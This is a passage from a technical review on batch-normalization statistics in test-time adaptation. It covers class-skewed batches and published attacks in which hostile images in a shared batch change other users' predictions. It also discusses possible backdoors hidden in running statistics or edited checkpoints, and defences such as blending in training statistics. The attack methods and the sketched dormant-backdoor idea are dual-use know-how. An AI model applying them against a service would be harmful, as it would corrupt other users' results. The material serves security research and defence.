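Cutting the batch from 128 images to 16 lowered accuracy by less than two points, and even the small batches gave higher accuracy than the stored statistics. With the batch size held at 64, grouping the images by class lowered accuracy by about 36 points. The mirror images made almost no difference to this drop, so the statistics caused it. Grouping left the network less accurate than it was without adaptation, and not much better than guessing among seven classes, which would score about 14%.

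This is Saffarini's same-class effect, caused here by the order in which the data arrives, as with Biswas's unshuffled traffic records. A production-line camera or a hospital scanner that handles one type of case each morning could produce a similar stream, and an attacker could create one deliberately.

Even when recalibration raises average accuracy, it makes some correct predictions wrong. In the shuffled condition with batches of 64, the new statistics corrected predictions on 19.4% of all images but introduced errors on 12.1%. In the grouped condition, they corrected 6.6% and introduced errors on 34.8%.

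A batch long enough to include the other classes can avoid this kind of skew, but not when the whole target dataset has a different class mix from the training data. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of leaf photos and recomputed their normalization statistics on the entire test set of another. ResNet50's macro-F1 fell by 0.119 on average, and all six transfers between collections got worse. EfficientNet-B0 lost 0.060 on average, while MobileNetV2 gained 0.013.

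Paul measured the difference in class mix by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between class shares. Going from a 50–50 mix to 80–20 gives a distance of 0.3. Larger distances tended to go with greater harm (rank correlation 0.62 over 18 results). This is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because the results come from six transfers with three networks each, and each transfer has only one class mix. Still, the formula for the expected mean predicts a correlation in this direction. Each transfer also involved only two or three classes, so a change in their shares could move the channel means a long way.

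*Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* warns that statistics from a batch of several image styles can be counterproductive. On PACS, however, the model scored slightly higher with batches that mixed paintings, cartoons and sketches (59.7%) than with one style at a time (58.2%). Perhaps all three styles differ from photos in similar ways, so that one correction suits them all.

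One remedy is to check the new statistics against a few labels before relying on them. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* introduces PORTAL, a program that uses the correct labels of a few images to choose between the adapted and unadapted predictions for each batch. On the grouped PACS stream, it reached 51.3% accuracy using about 188 labels. It avoided the collapse but was barely more accurate than the unadapted model.

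### When one-sided batches overwrite the stored statistics

In the PACS experiment, the damage from a one-sided batch ended with that batch, because the model never saved the batch's statistics. In training mode, the damage accumulates. In the early *PURGE* runs that collapsed to 21.6% accuracy, each single-class batch pulled the running statistics further towards the class to be forgotten.

The stored statistics can change faster than the weights. The final method in *PURGE* needs only about 70 gradient steps, but at PyTorch's default setting, 70 single-class batches would leave less than 0.1% of the original statistics. It also passes a batch of retained data through the network at every step, which would help, but not enough. If both batches updated the statistics in turn, the class to be forgotten would get about half the weight, compared with a tenth in the original training data.

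Bad running statistics may not explain the whole collapse. Saffarini's network kept 65.4% accuracy with statistics from the wrong class, compared with 21.6% for the collapsed network, although the two networks may differ in how sensitive they are. Training mode also normalizes with the one-sided batch at each gradient step, so the weights adjust to distorted signals. Evaluation mode prevents both problems, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. Restoring the original statistics in a collapsed checkpoint would separate their effects.

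*PURGE* warns that any unlearning method that uses single-class batches may fail in the same way. Unlearning often targets a whole class, so such batches arise naturally.

### Adapting from one input at a time

A single image is the smallest possible batch, and it always belongs to one class. Normalizing it with its own statistics may therefore remove part of the evidence for that class, so methods that adapt to single images have to get most of their information elsewhere.

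The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that researchers commonly use batches of 200 on corrupted CIFAR images, and calls reliance on batch size unrealistic for deployed models. It describes MixNorm, which estimates statistics for each image and refines them with a moving average over earlier ones. The moving average reduces sampling noise, but it will still be skewed if the recent images all came from one class.

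*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes OriTTA, a method that doesn't compute new statistics. In networks with batch normalization, it keeps the running statistics fixed and trains only the affine parameters. Before deployment, it creates one artificial image per class by adjusting an image of random pixels until the model assigns it to that class. It then uses these images and the final layer's weights to calculate a target point for each class among the model's internal features. When a real image's features are already near the target for its predicted class, OriTTA takes a gradient step that moves them closer.

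Because the predictions may be wrong, OriTTA also keeps one recent image per predicted class and regularly reclassifies these images. If more than a quarter of them receive the same label, it restores the original affine parameters.

Hwang and colleagues tested OriTTA on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, one image at a time, restoring the model before each new corruption. It scored 73.4% when the images were shuffled and 69.0% when they arrived class by class. TENT, also with fixed running statistics, scored 46.7% and 43.5%. For the same architecture and corruptions, Guha Majumdar and Saha report 56.5% without adaptation and 79.6% with new statistics from shuffled batches of 200. TENT on single images was therefore worse than no adaptation, while OriTTA recovered most of the benefit of large batches.

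OriTTA still lost 4.4 points when images were grouped by class, because its gradient steps also depend on which images arrive. Those steps take time too. A full run on ImageNet-C took 5.4 hours, compared with 1.3 hours without adaptation.

Another recent method, NEO, uses no gradient steps. According to Hwang and colleagues, it keeps a running mean of the features that enter the final layer and subtracts that mean from each new image's features. They argue that after a long run of images from one class, the mean reflects the class instead of the corruption. NEO would then have the same weakness as skewed batch statistics, even in a network without batch normalization.

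## Can a few hostile inputs change the predictions given to other users?

A few hostile inputs can change other users' predictions if the operator lets users' inputs influence the model's normalization or weights. For example, a photo-labelling service might collect images from many users into batches of 200 and normalize each batch with that batch's statistics, to cope with blur and bad weather. Someone who uploads ten specially designed images can change the label on another user's ordinary photo in the same batch. This attack does not work on a model that runs in evaluation mode with fixed running statistics.

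### How one user's images reach another's

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch, and an attacker who controls a share p of the images raises their values in that channel by d. The batch mean rises by pd. Relative to the new mean, the hostile values have moved up by (1 − p)d and all the others have moved down by pd, which adds

p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

to the variance. With p = 5% and d = 20, the mean moves from 0 to 1 and the variance rises from 1 to 20.

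Before the attack, two ordinary images with values of +1 and −1 in this channel kept those values after normalization. After the attack, the first becomes (1 − 1)/√20 = 0 and the second becomes (−1 − 1)/√20 ≈ −0.45. If the network then replaces negative numbers with zero, the next layer receives 0 from this channel for both images, and the difference between them in this channel is lost.

Neither formula includes the batch size. A larger batch therefore dilutes a fixed number of hostile images, but it does not protect against an attacker who can send enough images to keep the same share of the batch.

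Small changes matter too. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, derive how a change in one input's value x_i affects another input's normalized value z_t. For a batch of n values with standard deviation σ, the rate of change is

−(1 + z_i z_t)/(nσ)

where z_i is the normalized value of the input that changes. (Their final line has a minus sign in place of the plus, apparently a slip, since it doesn't follow from the line before.) With n = 200 and σ = 1, raising an average value by 1 lowers the other normalized values by about 0.005. That is tiny, but a deep network has thousands of channels, and an attacker can look for changes that push one particular image in the same direction in many of them at once.

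### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues used this link in the Distribution Invading Attack, the first demonstration that hostile inputs to an adapting model can change its predictions for other users' unaltered images. The attacker adds a few images to a batch but can't alter the others. The attacker has no access to the training data and doesn't need to know which adaptation method the operator uses, but knows the model's current weights and can read every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might.

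The attack can have three goals. A targeted attack makes the model give one chosen image a particular wrong label. An indiscriminate attack raises the error rate on everybody's images. In a stealthy targeted attack, the attacker also tries to preserve accuracy on the other images so that nobody notices.

The attacker looks for images that make the adapted model err in the desired way. But the adapted model depends on those images, because the operator's method recomputes the statistics, and often takes a gradient step, on the batch that contains them. Wu and colleagues simplified the problem by leaving out the gradient step and tracking only the statistics. This cut the calculation time to about a tenth and generally changed the success rate by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the attack works mainly through the statistics, even against methods that also take a gradient step.

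In the main experiment, each batch contained 200 images with a medium level of corruption. Wu and colleagues picked one image and one wrong label at random in each batch, and counted the attack as successful only if the model gave the image that exact label. They tested new batch statistics alone, TENT, and four methods that train the affine parameters on the model's own predictions ("self-labelling" in the table). They used a ResNet-26 for CIFAR-10-C and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100-C, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C.

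| Dataset | Hostile share | New statistics alone | TENT | Self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23–25% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 55.5% | 45.7% | 46–49% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 92.8% | 83.9% | 83–87% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5% | 46.8% | 26.4% | 26–32% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 93.7% | 72.8% | 72–87% |
| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 80.8% | 75.7% | 58–70% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 93–97% |

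On ImageNet-C, ten hostile images out of 200 gave a success rate above 92% with every method. On CIFAR-10-C, it took about four times as many hostile images to reach a similar success rate.

The difference probably arises partly because ImageNet photos are larger, which gives the attacker 49 times as many pixels to adjust in each hostile image. The model's certainty also seems to matter. When only the normalization statistics were replaced, an attack with five hostile images succeeded on every ImageNet-C target with defocus blur but on only 48% of brightened targets, which the model classifies most accurately.

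An indiscriminate attack needs more images because it has to make the model misclassify many inputs at once. With 20% hostile images on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate on other users' images rose from 10.7% to 28.0%. On ImageNet-C, 10% hostile images raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%. The stealthy targeted attack, with 20% hostile images on CIFAR-10-C, succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about two percentage points.

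Wu and colleagues also compared the statistics of all 53 normalization layers in a ResNet-50 with and without the attack. The statistics barely changed in most layers and differed greatly only in the last few. The real attack is therefore subtler than the one-channel example with d = 20, because its images can produce ordinary activations in the first layers and still distort the statistics in the last ones.

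### Batch size, architecture and camouflage

Wu and colleagues varied the batch size from 10 to 200 while keeping 10% of the images hostile. When only the normalization statistics were updated, the attack's success rate stayed between 55% and 61% on CIFAR-10-C and at almost 100% on ImageNet-C, as the formulas would suggest. On CIFAR-100-C it fell from 94% in batches of 200 to 75% in batches of 10, where the attacker controls a single image.

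In that test, every small batch contained one of the attacker's images, which might not happen in a real service. If 10% of all incoming images are hostile and the operator assigns them to batches of ten at random, about 35% of batches will contain none. A batch of 200 will almost always contain some.

Which architecture is most vulnerable depends on how many images the attacker controls. With 40 hostile images in 200 on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against ResNet-26, 94% against a wider residual network (WRN-28) and 79% against VGG-19, an older design with fewer normalization layers. With ten hostile images, VGG-19 was the easiest target, at 42%, compared with 26% for ResNet-26 and 16% for WRN-28. Wu and colleagues first suggested that more normalization layers make a model more vulnerable, then limited the claim to attackers who control enough images.

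Hostile images can look normal. When Wu and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to an almost invisible 8 steps out of 255, they needed 32 hostile images in a batch of 200 for nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C. They also hid the attack in specially designed snow and fog. Against a model that updated only its normalization statistics, 20 such images in a batch of snowy photos succeeded 64% of the time, and the equivalent attack with fog succeeded 84% of the time.

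Adversarial training made the attack harder but did not stop it. On ImageNet-C, it cut the success rate by about 80 percentage points when there were eight hostile images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

### How much the attacker has to know

Customers of an online service can rarely read one another's uploads, and a model that trains as it runs has different weights after every batch. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, therefore argue that Wu's assumptions exaggerate the danger. They also object to the setup in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023), where the attacker knows much less but submits all the hostile images before anyone else's images arrive. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*,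 say that FCA, a 2025 attack by Rifat and colleagues, also works without access to the model's current weights or other users' inputs. The table compares the attacks' assumptions.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Reads others' inputs | Position of hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, main test | Current weights | Yes | In the target's batch |
| Wu and colleagues, relaxed test | Current weights | No | In the target's batch, or spread at random |
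| Cong and colleagues | Type of training data | No | Before other users' inputs |
| Su and colleagues | Original weights, and outputs for the attacker's own inputs | No | Between other users' batches |
| Rifat and colleagues | Original weights | No | In batches shared with other users |

Seeing the other inputs helps an attacker most when they control very few images. Wu and colleagues tested this on 25 batches of noisy ImageNet-C photos, where the attacker could no longer see the other inputs and used similar photos from the training set instead. With five hostile images, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 64% when the model only recomputed its statistics, and from 92% to 52% when it used TENT. With ten, the rates were still 100% and 92%. Spreading the hostile images over random batches lowered the five-image rates to 60% and 44%, a difference of one or two batches, and didn't change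 the ten-image rates. The attacker still knew the model's weights and apparently the target image, since the attack optimizes that image's label.

Su's objection about live weights applies only to some methods. If an operator only recomputes the statistics, the weights never change, so anyone who has the original checkpoint also has the current weights. Many services start from a public checkpoint. The objection is stronger against TENT and other methods that take gradient steps.

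The attacker in Cong and colleagues' study sees neither the model's weights nor its answers. The attacker trains a substitute on similar data, designs images that fool the substitute, and submits them in the hope that they also harm the real model. Ten such images cut one model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. That model used test-time training, which updates the network's weights by having it predict how far each image has been rotated. An attacker with very little access can therefore do damage, but here the damage came through the weight updates. When hostile images made up a tenth of the inputs, accuracy fell by only 6.13 points. Cong and colleagues also report that TENT is vulnerable, as is DUA, a method that updates the running statistics.

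Su and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods under their own rules. Their attacker starts with the original weights and uses the output probabilities for the hostile images to keep a private copy of the model up to date. The table gives error rates on other users' images in CIFAR-10-C, where the error without adaptation was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu's attack, adapted to the new rules | Strongest attack tested |
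|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.6% | 34.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

Wu's attack has almost no effect here, but Su and colleagues changed several conditions at once. The attacker no longer had access to the live weights or the other inputs, and apparently no longer shared a batch with ordinary images. Su and colleagues' formal definition mixes hostile and ordinary images in one batch, but their account of the experiments places hostile batches between ordinary ones. Losing the shared batch probably mattered most. Su and colleagues note that biased normalization has little effect once the hostile and ordinary images are in separate batches, and Wu's relaxed test shows that an attacker inside the batch doesn't need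 to read the other images.

Their attacker is also much less realistic in one respect, because it supplied half of all the images in the experiment, compared with 5% in Wu's best-known result. A service might well notice if one customer supplied half its traffic. The attacker could also change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range.

Access to the live weights helped the attacker little. TENT's error under the strongest attack was 73.9% when the attacker used the private copy and 73.6% when the attacker used the real model. However, the copy depends on the service returning full probabilities, and it would be harder to maintain if the service returned only a label.

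For an operator, the most useful comparison may be with no adaptation. With half the images hostile, four of the seven methods were still more accurate than the unadapted model on CIFAR-10-C, and all four methods that Su and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C were too. But these are average error rates, and an attacker who wants one particular image misclassified might succeed without changing the average.

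Nguyen and Nguyen provide some evidence on that kind of attack when the attacker knows only the original weights. They adapted FCA to redirect images that carry a chosen trigger, and it succeeded on 50% to 63% of them in CIFAR-10-C. The original version succeeded on only 5% to 7%. These results show that an attacker who shares a batch with the victims can steer specific predictions without seeing the victims' images or the live weights. They don't measure how well FCA achieves its own goal, because the original version takes no account of triggers.

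*R.I.P* (2024) goes further with an attack that needs no weights, source data or view of other inputs. The attack makes a continually adapting model collapse, which is a cruder goal than choosing which image the model gets wrong.

### When the harm outlasts the batch

If the operator computes new statistics for each batch and then discards them, the harm ends with that batch, so the attacker's inputs have to be in the same batch as the victim's every time. Giving each customer separate batches would stop the attack, but it would also produce more of the small and one-sided batches that make new statistics unreliable.

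The harm lasts longer if the operator updates the running statistics and uses them for later predictions. In the earlier example, 5% of a batch moved the batch's mean to 1 and its variance to 20. With PyTorch's default setting, that single batch moves the stored mean from 0 to 0.1 and the stored variance from 1 to 2.9. After ten clean batches, the stored variance is still about 1.7. If the attacker contaminates 22 batches in a row, the stored mean reaches 0.9 and the stored variance about 18. Once the attacker stops, the damage fades at the same rate.

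DUA follows a slightly different rule. As Cong and colleagues describe it, the method creates a small batch from each incoming image by flipping, cropping and rotating it, and then moves the running statistics towards that batch. The weight of each new image starts a little above or near 0.1 and shrinks towards a fixed minimum:

weight of image t = 0.1wᵗ + ξ

Here w is a number below 1 that sets how fast the weight shrinks, and ξ is the minimum weight. With w = 0.9 and ξ = 0.01, for example, if the first ten images are hostile, they account for 51% of the stored statistics, and still for 37% after ten ordinary images. If the ordinary images come first, the hostile ones account for only 27%. This supports Su's complaint about letting the attacker go first, at least for this method.

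Gradient steps can do more lasting harm, since clean images don't automatically restore the weights. Once hostile images have pushed a model that uses TENT towards wrong answers, later images can reinforce the error. This can happen even without an attacker. In Su and colleagues' long runs on CIFAR-100-C, TENT's error reached 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted model.

Filtering the images a model learns from reduces the damage. Under Su and colleagues' strongest attack on CIFAR-10-C, a method that minimizes entropy on every image had 73.9% error. Ignoring images with uncertain predictions lowered this to 35.9%, and also requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image lowered it to 20.1%. But an attacker can adapt to such filters. Nguyen and Nguyen's hostile images passed filters of this kind because the model's predictions were even more confident on them than on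 ordinary images.

Lasting changes can also spread between devices. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies attacks on federated adaptation, in which many devices adapt their own copies of a model and a server regularly merges the results. The attack was stronger when the server merged more often. It did the most damage when the attacker had full access, a case the paper treats as an unrealistic upper bound, but it also worked when the attacker used a substitute model.

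None of these routes exists in a model that keeps its weights and running statistics fixed. Wu and colleagues showed mathematically that one input has no influence on another when a layer uses only the statistics from training. A user can still submit an adversarial image and get a wrong answer, but only for that image. In large language models, too, one input generally can't affect another through batch statistics.

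Freezing only the statistics doesn't fully protect other users if the model keeps taking gradient steps, because those steps still depend on everyone's inputs. Freezing them can also eliminate the benefit of adapting. When Wu and colleagues kept the gradient steps but used the original running statistics, accuracy on corrupted images fell by roughly 15% to 50%, depending on the benchmark and method.

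## Can the statistics be used to plant a hidden behaviour?

This may be possible, but nobody seems to have published a backdoor that consists only of altered running statistics. The closest result is a 2026 attack on test-time adaptation, in which hostile images in a batch made an untampered model give the attacker's label to about 90% of the images carrying a trigger. The experiments did not test whether the effect lasts once the hostile images are gone.

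### What the stored numbers can express

In evaluation mode, the running statistics set each channel's slope and offset, so editing them can imitate most changes to γ and β. The slope must keep the sign of γ, and with PyTorch's default ε its size can't exceed about 316 times |γ|. That limit is high, so the sign restriction is more likely to matter. The offset can take any value unless γ is zero.

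*Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) measured how much slopes (γ) and offsets (β) can do alone. The researchers froze a network's other parameters at their random starting values and trained only γ and β. In a 110-layer residual network, that left about 8,300 trainable numbers out of 1.7 million. The network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3% when they trained everything. A network with 866 layers reached 82%. On ImageNet, a 200-layer network had the right class among its top five guesses for 32% of photos, where chance would give 0.5%.

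The position of these parameters matters as well as their number. When Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of the affine parameters, the best results were only 56% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. The affine parameters act on whole channels, and training switched off between a quarter and a half of the channels by pushing γ close to zero. Someone editing the running statistics could also switch off a channel by storing a very large variance for it.

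Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, prove that a random network can reproduce any smaller fully connected network exactly, given the right scales and shifts. To copy a network with layers of 100 units, the random network needs twice as many layers, and every other one must have 10,000 units. The proof treats the means and variances as constants, as they are in evaluation mode. But it allows scales of either sign, so it doesn't apply directly to someone who can edit only the statistics.

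Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) avoid the sign problem in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* by changing only the biases, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input. Changing a stored mean but not the variance has the same effect as changing a bias. Their proof works because a wide enough random network almost certainly contains a good approximation of the network you want. Strongly negative biases then switch off the units outside that approximation.

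The proof requires extremely wide networks, but much smaller ones worked in practice. Williams and colleagues used one set of random weights in a network with 32,000 hidden units and learned a separate list of biases for each of seven tasks, such as recognizing digits, clothes or characters from different scripts. On most tasks, accuracy was close to that of a network of the same size with all 25 million parameters trained. Swapping one list of 32,000 numbers for another changed which task the network performed. A convolutional classifier allows less freedom because it has one offset per channel, shared by every position in the image.

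### Why this does not prove that a backdoor is feasible

Frankle's and Williams's networks had no earlier behaviour to preserve. A backdoor must leave the answers to ordinary images almost unchanged but change the answer when a small trigger appears. Whether slopes and offsets can do both depends on what the existing filters detect.

Suppose that one channel never exceeds 2.9 on ordinary images but reaches 3.5 when an image contains the trigger. An attacker can make the channel respond only to the trigger by storing a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.01. With γ = 1 and β = 0, and ignoring ε, ordinary images then give at most (2.9 − 3)/0.1 = −1, which the next function turns into 0, while an image with the trigger gives (3.5 − 3)/0.1 = 5.

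This has two drawbacks. The channel no longer passes on any information about ordinary images, so accuracy may fall. And the output of 5 only helps the attacker if the existing weights in later layers happen to make it favour the label the attacker wants, because editing statistics can't add a missing connection. A network with thousands of channels may well contain a suitable combination, but confirming that would take an experiment.

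Whether an offset can plant a hidden behaviour also depends on which layer it is in. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) describes an attack that edits a network's parameters to make it misclassify chosen images. Changing only the final layer's biases could work for one or two images, but not for four or more. A final-layer bias adds the same amount to a class's score for every input, so its effect can't depend on whether a trigger is present. An offset in an earlier layer can affect inputs with the trigger differently, because the function after it may pass on only the values above a threshold.

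### Hostile inputs in a live batch

The attack with the 90% success rate does not change the stored checkpoint. Nguyen and Nguyen consider a service that adapts one shared model to batches of 200 images from different users. The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or the other users' images. The trigger reaches the service through someone else, for example when another user photographs an object on which the attacker has put a sticker.

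The attack succeeds if the model gives that photo the attacker's chosen label, whatever the photo shows. It is more selective than the untriggered attacks described earlier. The attacker also tries to keep the model's other predictions looking normal so the operator doesn't notice.

In the main tests, the attacker supplied half of the images, the same share that Su and colleagues used. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255. The trigger was either a pattern in the four corners of the image or faint stripes across all of it. The table gives the range of success rates over five adaptation methods, including TENT. All five normalize with batch statistics and train the affine parameters.

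| Dataset | Model | Stripes | Corner pattern | Either trigger, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-32 | 90–96% | 79–93% | 3–4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-32 | 67–81% | 88–93% | Under 1% |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 95–97% | 88–92% | Under 1% |

The last column shows that the triggers did almost nothing without the hostile images.

The success rate depends heavily on the attacker's share of the batch. It averaged about 60% when the share varied at random between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was usually near 10%. The architecture also matters. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded only 37% to 76% of the time against a ResNet-50. Heavier corruption made the model easier to attack. With TENT and the corner pattern, the success rate rose from 72% at the mildest corruption level to 86% at the most severe.

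The trigger doesn't have to be visible. A slight warping of the image worked as a trigger at least 81% of the time with every adaptation method. The attack still succeeded 51% to 66% of the time against a defence that tries to remove trigger patches from images. CoTTA, an adaptation method that averages the model's weights over time, cut the success rate to about 13%, but the attacker could raise that to 41% by also blurring, cropping and flipping the hostile images.

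Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the effect to the shared batch statistics, and the way they prepare the hostile images supports this. The attacker runs the original model on simulated mixed batches and adjusts the images until the triggered ones get the chosen label. The simulation includes the shared statistics but apparently no gradient step. But every adaptation method tested took gradient steps, so the results don't show how well the attack would work through the statistics alone. Testing it on a model that only recomputes its statistics would show that.

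It is also unclear whether the effect outlasts the attacker's images. The attack requires the hostile and triggered images to be in the same batch, and Nguyen and Nguyen don't report what happens to triggered images in later batches that have no hostile images. In TENT, as Cong and colleagues describe it, each batch's statistics replace those of the batch before, but changes to the affine parameters γ and β remain, so any lasting effect on a model that uses TENT would have to come from those parameters.

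DUA keeps its running statistics from one image to the next, so hostile images can affect it for longer. Cong and colleagues attacked it by adding random noise to images. With the settings they used for DUA, ten hostile images at the start would still make up 14% of the stored statistics after another 100 ordinary images. This shows that a disturbance in the running statistics can persist for a while, but the attack was not a backdoor because it had no trigger and no target label.

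### Chosen recalibration or fine-tuning data

Recalibration could make the effect of hostile images permanent if the operator computed new statistics from images that an attacker supplied, saved those statistics and switched the model to evaluation mode. This is plausible, but there seems to be no published demonstration of a backdoor planted this way.

Nguyen and Nguyen's attack is the main reason to take this possibility seriously. Their hostile images help produce batch statistics under which the model mislabels triggered images, and an operator who saved similar statistics might save the behaviour with them. But in the live attack, the statistics are also computed from the triggered and ordinary images in the batch, and the affine parameters adapt at the same time. Fixed statistics would have to work for every later image without those adjustments. They would also have to preserve ordinary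 accuracy, which Saffarini found can collapse when someone substitutes the wrong statistics.

An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data has less need of the statistics, because the victim's training also changes the weights. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) studied backdoors that an attacker plants by fine-tuning an image classifier. Some of these also falsify the heat maps meant to show which part of an image influenced the answer. The attacks that changed the predicted label succeeded on 86% to 100% of triggered CIFAR-10 images when the affine parameters stayed frozen, and on 100% in networks without batch normalization.

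The other weights changed less when the affine parameters could also change. Kadir and colleagues conclude that the affine parameters learn part of the attack. This is consistent with how much these parameters can express, but it isn't evidence for a backdoor in the statistics alone, because the attacker trained the other weights in every version.

*EmInspector* (2024) studies backdoors in federated learning, where some of the devices that train a shared model may be malicious. The backdoor was more effective and lasted longer when the attacker froze the batch-normalization layers, leaving them out of the attack.

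Changes in the running statistics can even hinder an attacker. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), which describes how to plant backdoors by tampering with the code that trains a model, warns that a batch of inputs with identical labels can distort the running statistics. An attacker who trains on many triggered images with the same target label could therefore accidentally damage the model's ordinary behaviour and draw attention to the attack.

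### An edited checkpoint

Editing a checkpoint is the most promising of the three routes for an attacker, because the statistics don't have to come from real images. But here too, nobody seems to have published a demonstration that works by changing the statistics alone.

The obvious experiment is to freeze the filters of an ordinary trained classifier and train only its affine parameters on a mix of normal and triggered images. If that produced a backdoor with little loss of accuracy, the experimenter could convert the new affine parameters into running statistics. Most slopes would probably keep their signs, because training would start from the existing values. Kadir and colleagues did nearly the opposite when they froze the affine parameters and trained the rest.

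Attacks on weights can succeed with very small edits. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the Targeted Bit Trojan, which flips 84 bits out of 88 million in a model and succeeds up to 92% of the time. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents an attack that trains a tiny network to detect the trigger, then overwrites a small part of the victim's model with it. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, the tiny network took up less than 0.05% of the model's capacity.

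By comparison, the 110-layer network in Frankle and colleagues' study has about 8,300 running statistics, which would give an attacker plenty of numbers to edit. The harder problem is detecting the trigger. The tiny network includes its own trigger detector, but an attacker who edits only the statistics has to make one from the model's existing filters.

That problem disappears if the attacker also trained the weights. The weights could contain an ordinary backdoor that the stored statistics keep inactive. For instance, the attacker could set one channel's mean so high that the channel never responds. The model would then pass a test for the backdoor, but a user who later recalibrated the statistics in good faith would restore the channel's true mean and enable the backdoor. This, too, follows from the formula but seems to be untested.

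### Comparison with an ordinary weight backdoor

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes. A hash of the full checkpoint covers both the weights and the running statistics, but a hash of the trained parameters alone would not change if the statistics did.

| Method | Demonstrated with a trigger? | Access needed | How long it lasts | Full-file hash changes? | Weights-only hash changes? |
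|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs in a live batch | Yes | Sending inputs to a shared, adapting model, and its original weights | Shown only with hostile inputs present | Only if the operator saves the adapted model | Only if the operator saves changed weights or affine parameters |
| Chosen recalibration data | No | Supplying the data | Until the next honest recalibration | Yes | No |
| Edited running statistics | No | Supplying or altering the checkpoint | Until the next honest recalibration | Yes | No |
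| Ordinary weight backdoor | Yes | Training data, training code or the checkpoint | Often until someone changes the weights | Yes | Yes |

A recipient can detect an edited checkpoint by comparing the hash of the full file with a trusted hash from before the edit. This is less useful after recalibration, which changes the hash whether the data is clean or malicious. Fine-tuning causes the same problem for both kinds of hash. If the original publisher is the attacker, every hash will match, wherever the backdoor is.

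A hash of only the weights would miss a backdoor in the running statistics. A team might still prefer it to a full-file hash, which changes when someone runs the model in training mode. But an attacker who doesn't expect a weights-only hash gains little from using the statistics, because backdoors in the weights already work very well. The one in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* succeeded 99% of the time on ImageNet, and a fully trained ResNet-18 had the same ordinary accuracy, 65.3%, with or without it. Recalibration would overwrite a backdoor that existed only in the running statistics, but it may not remove one in the weights.

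## Can the statistics be estimated in a way that resists manipulation?

Better estimates can limit how far a few hostile images move the statistics, but some influence remains as long as the estimate uses other people's inputs. Published defences mix in the training statistics, replace the mean with the median, pull noisy estimates towards a common value, or compute separate statistics for each source of inputs.

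### Blending in the training statistics

Wu and colleagues tested two defenses against their attack. One blends the training statistics with the batch statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did to reduce sampling noise, but gives the training statistics a fixed share τ of the weight. The blend adds security because users can't alter the training statistics. In a batch of 200 images, τ = 0.6 gives the training statistics as much weight as 300 images.

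In the earlier example, hostile images made up 5% of a batch and moved a channel's mean from 0 to 1 and its variance from 1 to 20. With τ = 0.6, the layer would use a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 8.6. Ordinary values of +1 and −1 then become 0.20 and −0.48, so they still differ after the next function replaces negative numbers with zero. Without blending, both were 0 at that point. But blending scales down the attacker's effect without capping it, so hostile values 2.5 times as extreme would move the blended mean to 1.

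The other repair uses only the training statistics in the last few normalization layers, where the attack causes most of the distortion. The earlier layers keep the blend, so they can still correct for blur and noise.

On ImageNet-C, with 20 hostile images in a batch of 200, the two repairs together lowered the attack's success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 by about 50 percentage points, from nearly 100%. Accuracy on other images hardly changed. With 40 hostile images, the reduction was only about 20 points on ImageNet-C and about 45 points on the CIFAR benchmarks, where blending contributed 30 of those points.

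A moderate blend does not reduce accuracy on corrupted images. Accuracy was highest at about τ = 0.5, slightly better than with batch statistics alone, and fell sharply only above 0.7. However, Wu and colleagues point out that τ and the number of protected layers are hard to choose without knowing what kind of shift the model will encounter.

### Replacing the mean with the median

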